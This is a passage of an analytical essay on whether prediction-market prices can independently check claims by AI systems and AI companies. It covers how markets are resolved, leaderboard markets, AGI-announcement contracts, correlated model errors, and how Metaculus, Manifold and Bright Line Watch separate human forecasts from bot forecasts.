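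Kalshi's procedure is safer than letting a model decide alone, provided its employees answer before they see Harrison's suggestion. If a person is wrong on 2 percent of questions and a model on 5 percent, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.1 percent. If the same unclear wording misleads them both, both could be wrong on as many as 2 percent. Kalshi also uses Harrison to find ambiguous wording before a contract opens, which can prevent disputes. In January 2026, for example, the exact wording mattered in a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros". Kalshi settled it as No because the executive had said "Warner Brothers".

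UMA could let a model propose answers to sports and asset-price questions and leave other questions to people. People would still need to be able to appeal without risking the $750 bond, perhaps by getting it back for any reasonable objection.

### Sources that AI helps to write

The source named to resolve a question can also contain errors introduced by AI, for example if a newsroom uses a model to summarize a report or a research group uses one to update a map. It is unclear whether such an error has ever changed a payout. The map edit and the threats against Fabian show how much can depend on one source, but people were responsible for both.

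The danger is greatest when rules rely on what several news outlets report. Polymarket's rules for the Super Bowl market relied partly on a "consensus of credible reporting". If ten sites use language models to rewrite the same agency story, they look like ten independent sources even though all their information comes from one. Ordinary copying already has this effect. One of the people who wrote to Fabian complained that The Economic Times, an Indian news site, was repeating Fabian's account. That account appears to have been right, but the Economic Times article was not independent evidence about the missile.

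A market's price could also influence how the market is resolved. UMA notes that Polymarket has shown summaries written by Grok, xAI's language model, alongside its markets. Suppose an AI writes an article that treats a price of 97 cents as evidence that a deal has been signed, and an AI judge then cites the article. The traders' guess would then determine the official answer. This scenario is conjecture, but a rule against using market prices, or articles based on them, as evidence would have little downside.

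Rules can also require two sources that observed the event separately, such as an official record and a reporter at the scene. A delay before resolution gives a source's publisher time to correct errors. Archived copies let people check what a source showed at the deadline, but not whether it was right. An archive of the Myrnohrad map would have preserved the false advance, so archiving works only when combined with a delay or a second source.

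Kalshi bans employees of a source from trading on contracts that depend on it. This removes an obvious motive for changing a record, although an employee could still pass information to a friend. The ban doesn't prevent honest mistakes, which are more likely than deliberate changes when a model writes part of the record.

### Markets that resolve by an AI leaderboard

UMA gives "Which company has the best AI model by the end of August?" as an example of a complex question on Polymarket. Polymarket has resolved such markets using LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Traders are therefore predicting which company will lead that ranking, even if another company's model is better at most tasks.

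AI companies can aim directly for a high leaderboard ranking. In April 2025, Meta reached second place on LMArena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which differed from the version it released to the public. A leaderboard can also reward something other than the skill it is meant to measure. On ForecastBench, GPT-4.5 scored well by staying close to market prices.

A company can improve its chance of taking first place by entering several models, even if none is better than the others. Suppose two companies' models are all equally good and their ratings differ only by chance. If one company enters one model and the other enters ten, the second company has a ten in eleven chance of taking first place. The market price may reflect these odds correctly, but a reader who takes it as evidence about model quality will be misled.

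Companies also control when they release a model. A release on August 30 instead of September 2 could decide the market, and an employee who knows the date could bet on it. Kalshi forbids trading by anyone who has inside information about a contract or can influence its outcome. This rule can't remove the company's own interest in the ranking, because first place is good publicity even if nobody at the company has bet.

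Better rules could make these markets harder to game. They could count only publicly available models and limit each company to one entry named in advance. They could also use each model's average rating over several weeks and split the payout if the leaders are within the margin of error. Delaying payment by a few days would give the leaderboard's operator time to remove entries that broke the leaderboard's rules. Even with these changes, LMArena would not measure which model is best for every purpose, so the contract's title should name the leaderboard.

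## Can a price set by AI systems still check what AI systems claim?

A price set partly by AI systems can still check an AI claim if well-funded traders disagree about the question and an outside record will soon settle it. Sports results meet both conditions, and central bank decisions mostly do. Prices are a weaker check on claims about when AI will reach a given level of ability, because the markets are small, the wait is long, and some contracts pay out based on the AI company's own statements. Markets can't settle moral claims, and very few can settle causal ones.

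### Three kinds of AI claim

A chatbot's statement about the world is the simplest kind of claim to check. Prediction markets are more useful for this when there is no record yet to check the claim against. If a chatbot says that Nvidia is the world's most valuable company, the stock market's closing figures are a better check than a prediction market. A reader could also look at a June 2026 Polymarket contract on whether Nvidia would hold that position on June 30, which stood at 94 percent and had drawn $3.15 million in volume, according to Struct.

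An AI system's forecast is easier to compare with a price because both are probabilities. In early November 2026, traders in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave about a 66 percent chance that the company would be worth between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion at its stock-market debut. If an AI system had forecast $2.5 trillion, its owner would have needed a good reason to disagree with traders who gave that valuation a less than 1 percent chance.

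A company's claim about its own models, such as that it has the best coding model, is the hardest kind to check because the company knows more than the traders do. Kalshi has a contract on which company will lead the coding ranking on LiveBench, a public test, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026. LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions so that models can't memorize the answers.

Forecasting platforms can check such claims too. Metaculus has pages that show predictions by public figures, including business leaders, next to its users' forecasts on related questions.

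### Markets on AI progress

The table lists markets on AI progress and the time left when each price was recorded. The data come from Struct, Accrue, and Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system as capable as a person. The October and coding prices come from two Taiwanese news reports, 吳's *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026) and 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026).

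| Question | Price | Volume | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI model, end of January 2026 | Settled | $29.0 million | None |
| Anthropic has the best model, end of June 2026 | 85% in June | $1.82 million | Weeks |
| Google has the best model, end of October 2026 | 70% in October | Not reported | 18 days |
| Anthropic leads in coding, December 31, 2026 | About 60% in August | Not reported | 4 months |
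| OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | Last Yes trade at 0.1 cents | $358,000 | None |
| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 | Not reported | $78,000 in June | 6 months |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | 44% in April | Not reported | Under 4 years |
| Any company announces AGI before 2031 | 73% in June | Not reported | 4.5 years |

The market on the best model in January drew about 80 times as much trading as the one on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025. The Information likewise reports nearly $10 million in bets on an OpenAI model release, another question with an early answer. The trading volume in the January market overstates how much traders knew, because about a quarter of it, $7.5 million, was in a contract on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that did not win.

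Prices for an outcome six months away can change completely. In December 2025, Polymarket gave Google a 65 percent chance of having the best model at the end of June 2026, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. By June, Anthropic was the favorite at 85 percent. The December price may still have been reasonable, since a 65 percent favorite should lose about a third of the time. But anyone who used it to check Anthropic's claims would have been much too skeptical.

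The coding contract is better designed, because LiveBench is outside the companies' control, but traders could overlook one of its rules. Kalshi lists nine companies, and every contract pays nothing if another company wins. A panel of eight, whom 商傳媒 describes as experts, gave that outcome a 9.5 percent chance. If they are right, the nine Yes prices should add up to about 90 cents instead of a dollar. Abacus.AI, which made the fifth-ranked model in August, was not on Kalshi's list. The panel also gave Anthropic only 35 percent and slightly favored OpenAI, so here readers can check the price and the panel's forecast against each other.

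The AGI markets are much worse checks on the companies. On Polymarket, official information from OpenAI is the main resolution source, and the rules on Solflare read "Outcome verified from OpenAI." An announcement would pay Yes holders even if every outside expert rejected it. In the market on any company, the announcement would have to use the word "AGI" on its own, so "AGI-level" wouldn't count. These prices are forecasts of what companies will announce. According to The Information, traders on Manifold thought AGI itself was as likely to arrive before 2036 as after. The figures come from different months and traders, but the gap is what one would expect if companies are likely to announce AGI before most people agree that it exists.

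### What an independent check needs

Four conditions have to hold before agreement between a price and an AI claim means much:

1. The traders' errors differ from those of the system or company making the claim.
2. The price does not come from the claim itself, for example through traders who ask the same chatbot.
3. Some traders have enough money to bet against the claim and expect to profit if they are right.
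4. Someone outside the claimant's influence records the outcome.

An example shows how much the first two conditions matter. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone has looked into it. A chatbot is right about such claims 80 percent of the time, and the outcome the market favors also turns out to be correct 80 percent of the time. Both support the claim. If their errors are independent, they both support a true claim 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and a false one 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the claim is 94 percent likely to be true (0.64/0.68).

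Now suppose the market copies the chatbot 80 percent of the time and judges independently otherwise. Both then support a true claim with probability 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8), or 0.768, and a false one with probability 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 0.168. A claim that both support is therefore only 82 percent likely to be true (0.768/0.936), barely more than the 80 percent based on the chatbot's answer alone.

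| How often the market copies the chatbot | Chance the claim is true if they agree | False claims by the chatbot that the market contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 80% |
| 20% of the time | 90% | 64% |
| 50% | 86% | 40% |
| 80% | 82% | 16% |
| Always | 80% | None |

The last column matters more to someone who wants to check the chatbot's claims. An independent market contradicts four in five of the chatbot's false claims, but a market that copies the chatbot 80 percent of the time contradicts fewer than one in six. When the copying market contradicts a claim, that is as informative as a contradiction from an independent market, because the copying market disagrees only when it hasn't copied. Either contradiction brings the claim back to even odds.

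Shared errors have the same effect even without copying. In this example, copying 80 percent of the time produces an error correlation of 0.8. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.40 between different model families. At that level, a claim that the market agreed with would be 87 percent likely to be true, and the market would contradict about half of the chatbot's false claims.

### The case that prices remain a check

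Traders who are wrong lose money, whether they are people or programs, and those losses reduce their influence on later prices. Suppose AI traders hold 90 percent of the money in a series of markets and people hold the rest. Each trader splits all their money between Yes and No in proportion to their probabilities. Half of the events happen. People always put the chance at 50 percent, and the AI traders always put it at 80 percent.

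The ratio of people's money to the AI traders' money falls to 0.625 times its previous value (0.5/0.8) each time an event happens, and rises to 2.5 times its previous value (0.5/0.2) each time one doesn't. After five of each, the ratio is about 9.3 times its starting value, and people hold slightly more than half of the money.

If the AI traders' estimate is 60 percent instead of 80, the same shift takes about 108 questions. A football league can provide ten results in a weekend, but the Federal Reserve takes 15 months to make ten scheduled decisions and more than 13 years to make 108. Losses therefore correct large, frequent errors quickly but barely correct small errors on rare events. In practice, correction would be even slower, because sensible traders don't stake all their money on each question and the owner of a losing program can add more.

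An AI trader can also profit by correcting other traders' mistakes. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, describes a Metaculus question on whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 7 percent. Two AI forecasting systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, put it at 100 and 99 percent because they had found that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had already filed to run for Congress. Metaculus then resolved the question as Yes. If the question had been a market contract priced at 7 cents, either system could have made 93 cents on each contract it bought.

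Preseen and FutureSearch also corrected another AI system, Mantic, which gave the same question 24 percent and didn't mention Lacore in its reasoning. So similar models can still reach different answers if one finds a document the others miss.

The argument also assumes that traders' opinions can't change the outcome. If every AI trader backs the same football team, their bets move the price without affecting the score. People can therefore judge a series of prices against results even when they can't tell which models produced the prices.

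### The case that they do not

AI traders may have little reason to disagree if most of them use models from a few companies. This can happen in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate credits to cover the model costs of bots in its tournaments, so the cheapest way to enter is to use a model from one of the three. Before the summer 2026 season, Metaculus expected to ask participants to use fewer OpenAI credits, which had been running out fastest. The donations help hobbyists compete, but they also encourage them to use models from the companies whose claims an outsider might want to check.

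Agreement between the Metaculus community and AI forecasters is hard to interpret. Across Bright Line Watch's 38 questions about threats to American democracy in 2027 and 2028, the Metaculus community prediction had a correlation of 0.88 with the median of three AI forecasts. People and AI systems may have reached similar conclusions separately, they may have read the same news, or some may have seen the others' forecasts. The correlation was only 0.65 for events that had not already happened in 2025 or 2026, so part of the agreement came from questions with an obvious precedent.

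The correlation was only 0.30 on 2025–2026 questions that were still open when the systems made their forecasts. The largest disagreements were mostly about whether something that had already happened met the question's wording. The AI systems found evidence that led Metaculus to resolve two questions and annul a third. In four other cases, Preseen, FutureSearch or both gave a high probability based on evidence that Bright Line Watch considered insufficient. For example, Preseen gave a 98 percent chance that a state had lost a law against abusive lawsuits, while Metaculus forecasters gave 3 percent. Later events could still resolve those four questions as Yes.

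Traders also get a poor return for disagreeing with the price when a question won't be settled for years. In June 2026, the contract on any company announcing AGI before 2030 cost 71 cents, so betting against it cost about 29 cents. If savings accounts pay 4 percent and the exchange pays no interest, 29 cents in savings would grow to about 33 cents by 2030. A trader should therefore bet against the announcement only if she puts its chance below 67 percent, and by the same calculation, bet on it only if she puts its chance above 81 percent. Even without fees, the price can stay at 71 cents as long as everyone's estimate is between those two figures.

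Some claims may never resolve. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch answered 7 percent, Preseen 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster 5 to 10 percent. The forecasts are similar, but the two AI systems may rely on the same models and studies, and none of the three forecasts will be scored before 2040. FutureSearch also warned that the outcome might be impossible to measure, because nobody routinely counts colds nationwide.

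A market without a clear outcome has to pay out on something else. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* stood at 60 percent under rules that allowed it to resolve to its creator's estimate if no clear result appeared. In that case, traders had to predict the creator's opinion. The creator promised not to trade.

Most of these weaknesses would exist without any AI traders. By Bitquery's count, machine-run wallets handled only about 16 percent of the money on Polymarket more than a week before settlement. For claims about AI progress, small markets and outcomes that companies control are therefore a greater problem today than AI traders that reach similar conclusions. That could change if automated trading spreads to questions that take a long time to settle, where a few similar programs could easily outweigh everyone else.

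### Four test cases

The table applies the four conditions to four kinds of claim.

| Claim | Different errors | Price not derived from the claim | Traders able to disagree | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports result | Mostly | Yes | Many | Yes |
| Central bank decision | Partly | Yes, but the AI forecast may come from the price | Many | Yes |
| Date of an AI capability | Doubtful | Partly | Few | Depends on the contract |
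| Moral or causal claim | Unknown | No usable price | None | No |

If a chatbot predicts that a team will win, the price is a good check because bookmakers and many bettors study the same match, and the result comes within hours. Some of this information reaches prediction markets through bots. In a Manifold discussion about keeping bots out of sports questions, users noted that bots can profit from odds that are publicly available elsewhere. A price set this way can still expose the chatbot's mistakes because it is copied from the bookmakers rather than the chatbot, though it adds nothing to the bookmakers' own odds.

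An AI system forecasting a central bank's next rate decision may lean on the market price, as the system in the Financial Times test did. If its forecast agrees with the market, an outsider has therefore learned little more than the price. A forecaster who hasn't seen the price is a better check on both the AI forecast and the market. Each decision comes on a known date, but there are so few that it takes years to find out which source forecasts better.

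Models and people may share errors about when AI will reach a given capability, since Spiro found that both overstated the chances of technology events. People can also underestimate AI. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15 percent chance that a bot would win the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten, and one did. This single result doesn't show a bias, because an event with a 15 percent chance should happen about one time in seven.

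Insiders make the problem harder, because a company knows its release dates and unpublished test results. The price leaves this information out if employees obey the trading rules, and may just reflect the company's own view if they don't. In either case, a contract on a named public test is a better check than one on the word "AGI", because at least the company can't declare the result itself.

**A moral or causal claim.** Metaculus asks for questions about facts, not opinions, and gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of one that is too ambiguous. Bright Line Watch avoids this ambiguity by asking what rating, from 0 to 100, political scientists will give American democracy at the end of 2026. Metaculus forecasters expect 51, while Mantic and FutureSearch both expect 56. The survey will show whose forecast was closer to the experts' rating, but not whether the experts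 are right about democracy, and still less whether a policy is just.

Traders can bet on what will happen if a policy goes ahead, but the resulting price can be badly misleading about the policy's effect. Suppose hiring more police always cuts the chance of rising crime by 10 percentage points. Without extra police, that chance is 70 percent when the outlook is bad and 30 percent when it is good, and the two outlooks are equally common. A city hires in 80 percent of the bad situations and 20 percent of the good ones. If traders know all this but not the current outlook, they should put the chance of rising crime at 52 percent if the city hires and 38 percent if it doesn't, which makes hiring appear to increase crime.

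Crime rises in 52 percent of the cities that hire (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%), because most of them were already in trouble. It rises in 38 percent of the cities that don't (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30%). Two perfectly accurate markets, one for each choice, would therefore make hiring appear to raise the risk by 14 percentage points, when it lowers the risk by 10.

Metaculus runs pairs of questions like these and annuls the one about the choice that wasn't made, so nobody scores that forecast. Alexander argues that no wording can make a conditional market express the causal claim people usually have in mind. He suggests asking an AI forecaster the causal question directly, which might give a useful answer, but there would be no result to check it against. The markets would give the right comparison if the city chose at random, because its choice would then be unrelated to the outlook, but few governments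 would agree to make an important decision that way.

### How platforms keep human and machine forecasts apart

As of October 2025, Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction and its other aggregates by default, and displays the label "Include Bots" when an aggregate counts them. Bots that copy the community prediction therefore don't normally keep it from moving. Metaculus also hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that early forecasts don't influence later ones too much.

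Metaculus also separates bots from human forecasters in its bot tournaments. According to Metaculus, the 2024 rules allowed only bot accounts to forecast and banned anyone from submitting a bot's forecasts by hand. It also says that questions closed before the community prediction appeared, so bots couldn't copy it, and that the Pros answered their questions in a private project.

Prize rules keep some contests mainly human. Under Metaculus's July 2026 rules, bots could not win money in the Metaculus Cup, but they could win prizes in the bot tournaments and in Market Pulse. Market Pulse has a prize pool of about $7,000, and its forecasters keep updating numerical forecasts. In the fall 2026 Cup, Metaculus (2026) is also comparing its community prediction with one guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras, and will add $2,500 to the $5,000 prize pool if the community wins. This comparison would mean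 much less if many of the forecasts in the community prediction came from bots.

These rules depend on honest labels. Someone who asks a chatbot for a probability and types it into an ordinary account counts as a human forecaster.

Manifold allows bots and automated trading, according to its documentation from early 2026. Under an earlier version of its rules, it charged 0.25 units of play money for every order placed through its programming interface or by "any account marked as a bot." Charging and labeling bots can discourage trivial trades and help researchers count bots, but it can't produce a human-only price. Metaculus can recalculate its median without the bots because it has each person's forecast. In a market, people see the price after a bot has traded and change their own trades in response, so deleting the bot's trades afterward wouldn't show what price people would have reached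 without it.

Bright Line Watch publishes the forecasts of experts, the Metaculus community and AI systems separately. In July 2026 it surveyed 568 political scientists and asked them to forecast six events. Experts had been too pessimistic in the past, so it also published a version of their forecasts adjusted for that record. It then added the Metaculus community prediction and the forecasts of the AI systems Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. A separate page, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), gives the systems' written reasoning and the date of every forecast.

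One of the six questions asked whether at least two losing candidates in competitive Senate or governor races would refuse to concede in 2026:

| Source | Probability |
|---|---|
| Experts, adjusted for past pessimism | 14% |
| Metaculus community | 17% |
| Preseen | 26% |
| FutureSearch | 37% |
| Mantic | 42% |

Reporting only the average, about 27 percent, would hide that both human groups were below 20 percent and every AI system was above 25. On another question, whether the administration would order police to ignore a court ruling in 2027 or 2028, the Metaculus crowd gave 45 percent, while the adjusted experts and the AI systems gave 11 to 24 percent. With separate figures, readers can see which groups disagree and later find out which was right.

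Mantic made its forecasts on June 16, and the Metaculus figures are from August 11, so eight weeks of news could explain some of the differences. Collecting every forecast on the same day, before any group had seen the others', would prevent this.

### Disclosing models and keeping a human baseline

Begin and colleagues suggest requiring traders to disclose their models. Outsiders could then tell when most of the money bet on a company's model being the best came from programs running that model, and they would have good reason to discount the price.

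Metaculus already has a weaker form of disclosure, since bot makers must fill in a survey about their bots to be eligible for prizes. An exchange would find it harder to get honest answers. A trader can name one model and use another, and a single program may combine several. Public labels would also help copycats, and anyone planting false news could use them to choose which models to target. Even accurate labels would be of limited use, because a model's brand is a poor predictor of its errors.

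An exchange could avoid some of these problems by collecting the information privately and publishing, after a delay, only the share of money that each family of models trades. For a forecasting platform, measuring the similarity between bots' forecasts is more reliable than asking which models they use, because it doesn't depend on honest answers.

A human-only baseline, by contrast, shows what people know without AI. Such baselines are increasingly needed because people now use AI to forecast, usually with good reason. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment argues for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other," which is sensible advice for someone who just wants the most accurate number.

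AI help can make a person a better forecaster but a worse check on AI forecasts. Suppose a person's own estimate and an AI system's estimate are equally accurate and have independent errors. If she submits the average of the two, the variance of her error falls by half. Her errors then have a correlation of 0.71 with the AI system's, about as high as Begin and colleagues found between copies of one model. An outsider who averages her forecast with the AI forecast, thinking they are independent, gives the AI system's estimate three quarters of the weight. The error variance of that average is 25 percent higher than that of the forecast she submitted.

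A strict ban on AI would be hard to enforce, since forecasters work at home and search engines return AI-written text. Old forecasts avoid that problem but go out of date, as ForecastBench's 2024 human forecasts have.

A simpler approach is to have each person record one forecast before consulting any AI system or market price, and another afterward. The first would serve as the check and the second as the best estimate. Platforms could compare the two over many questions to see how much AI help improves accuracy and how much it makes people's errors more alike. To detect whether people consult a chatbot before their first forecast, a platform could supervise a small, randomly chosen group and compare its first forecasts with everyone else's.
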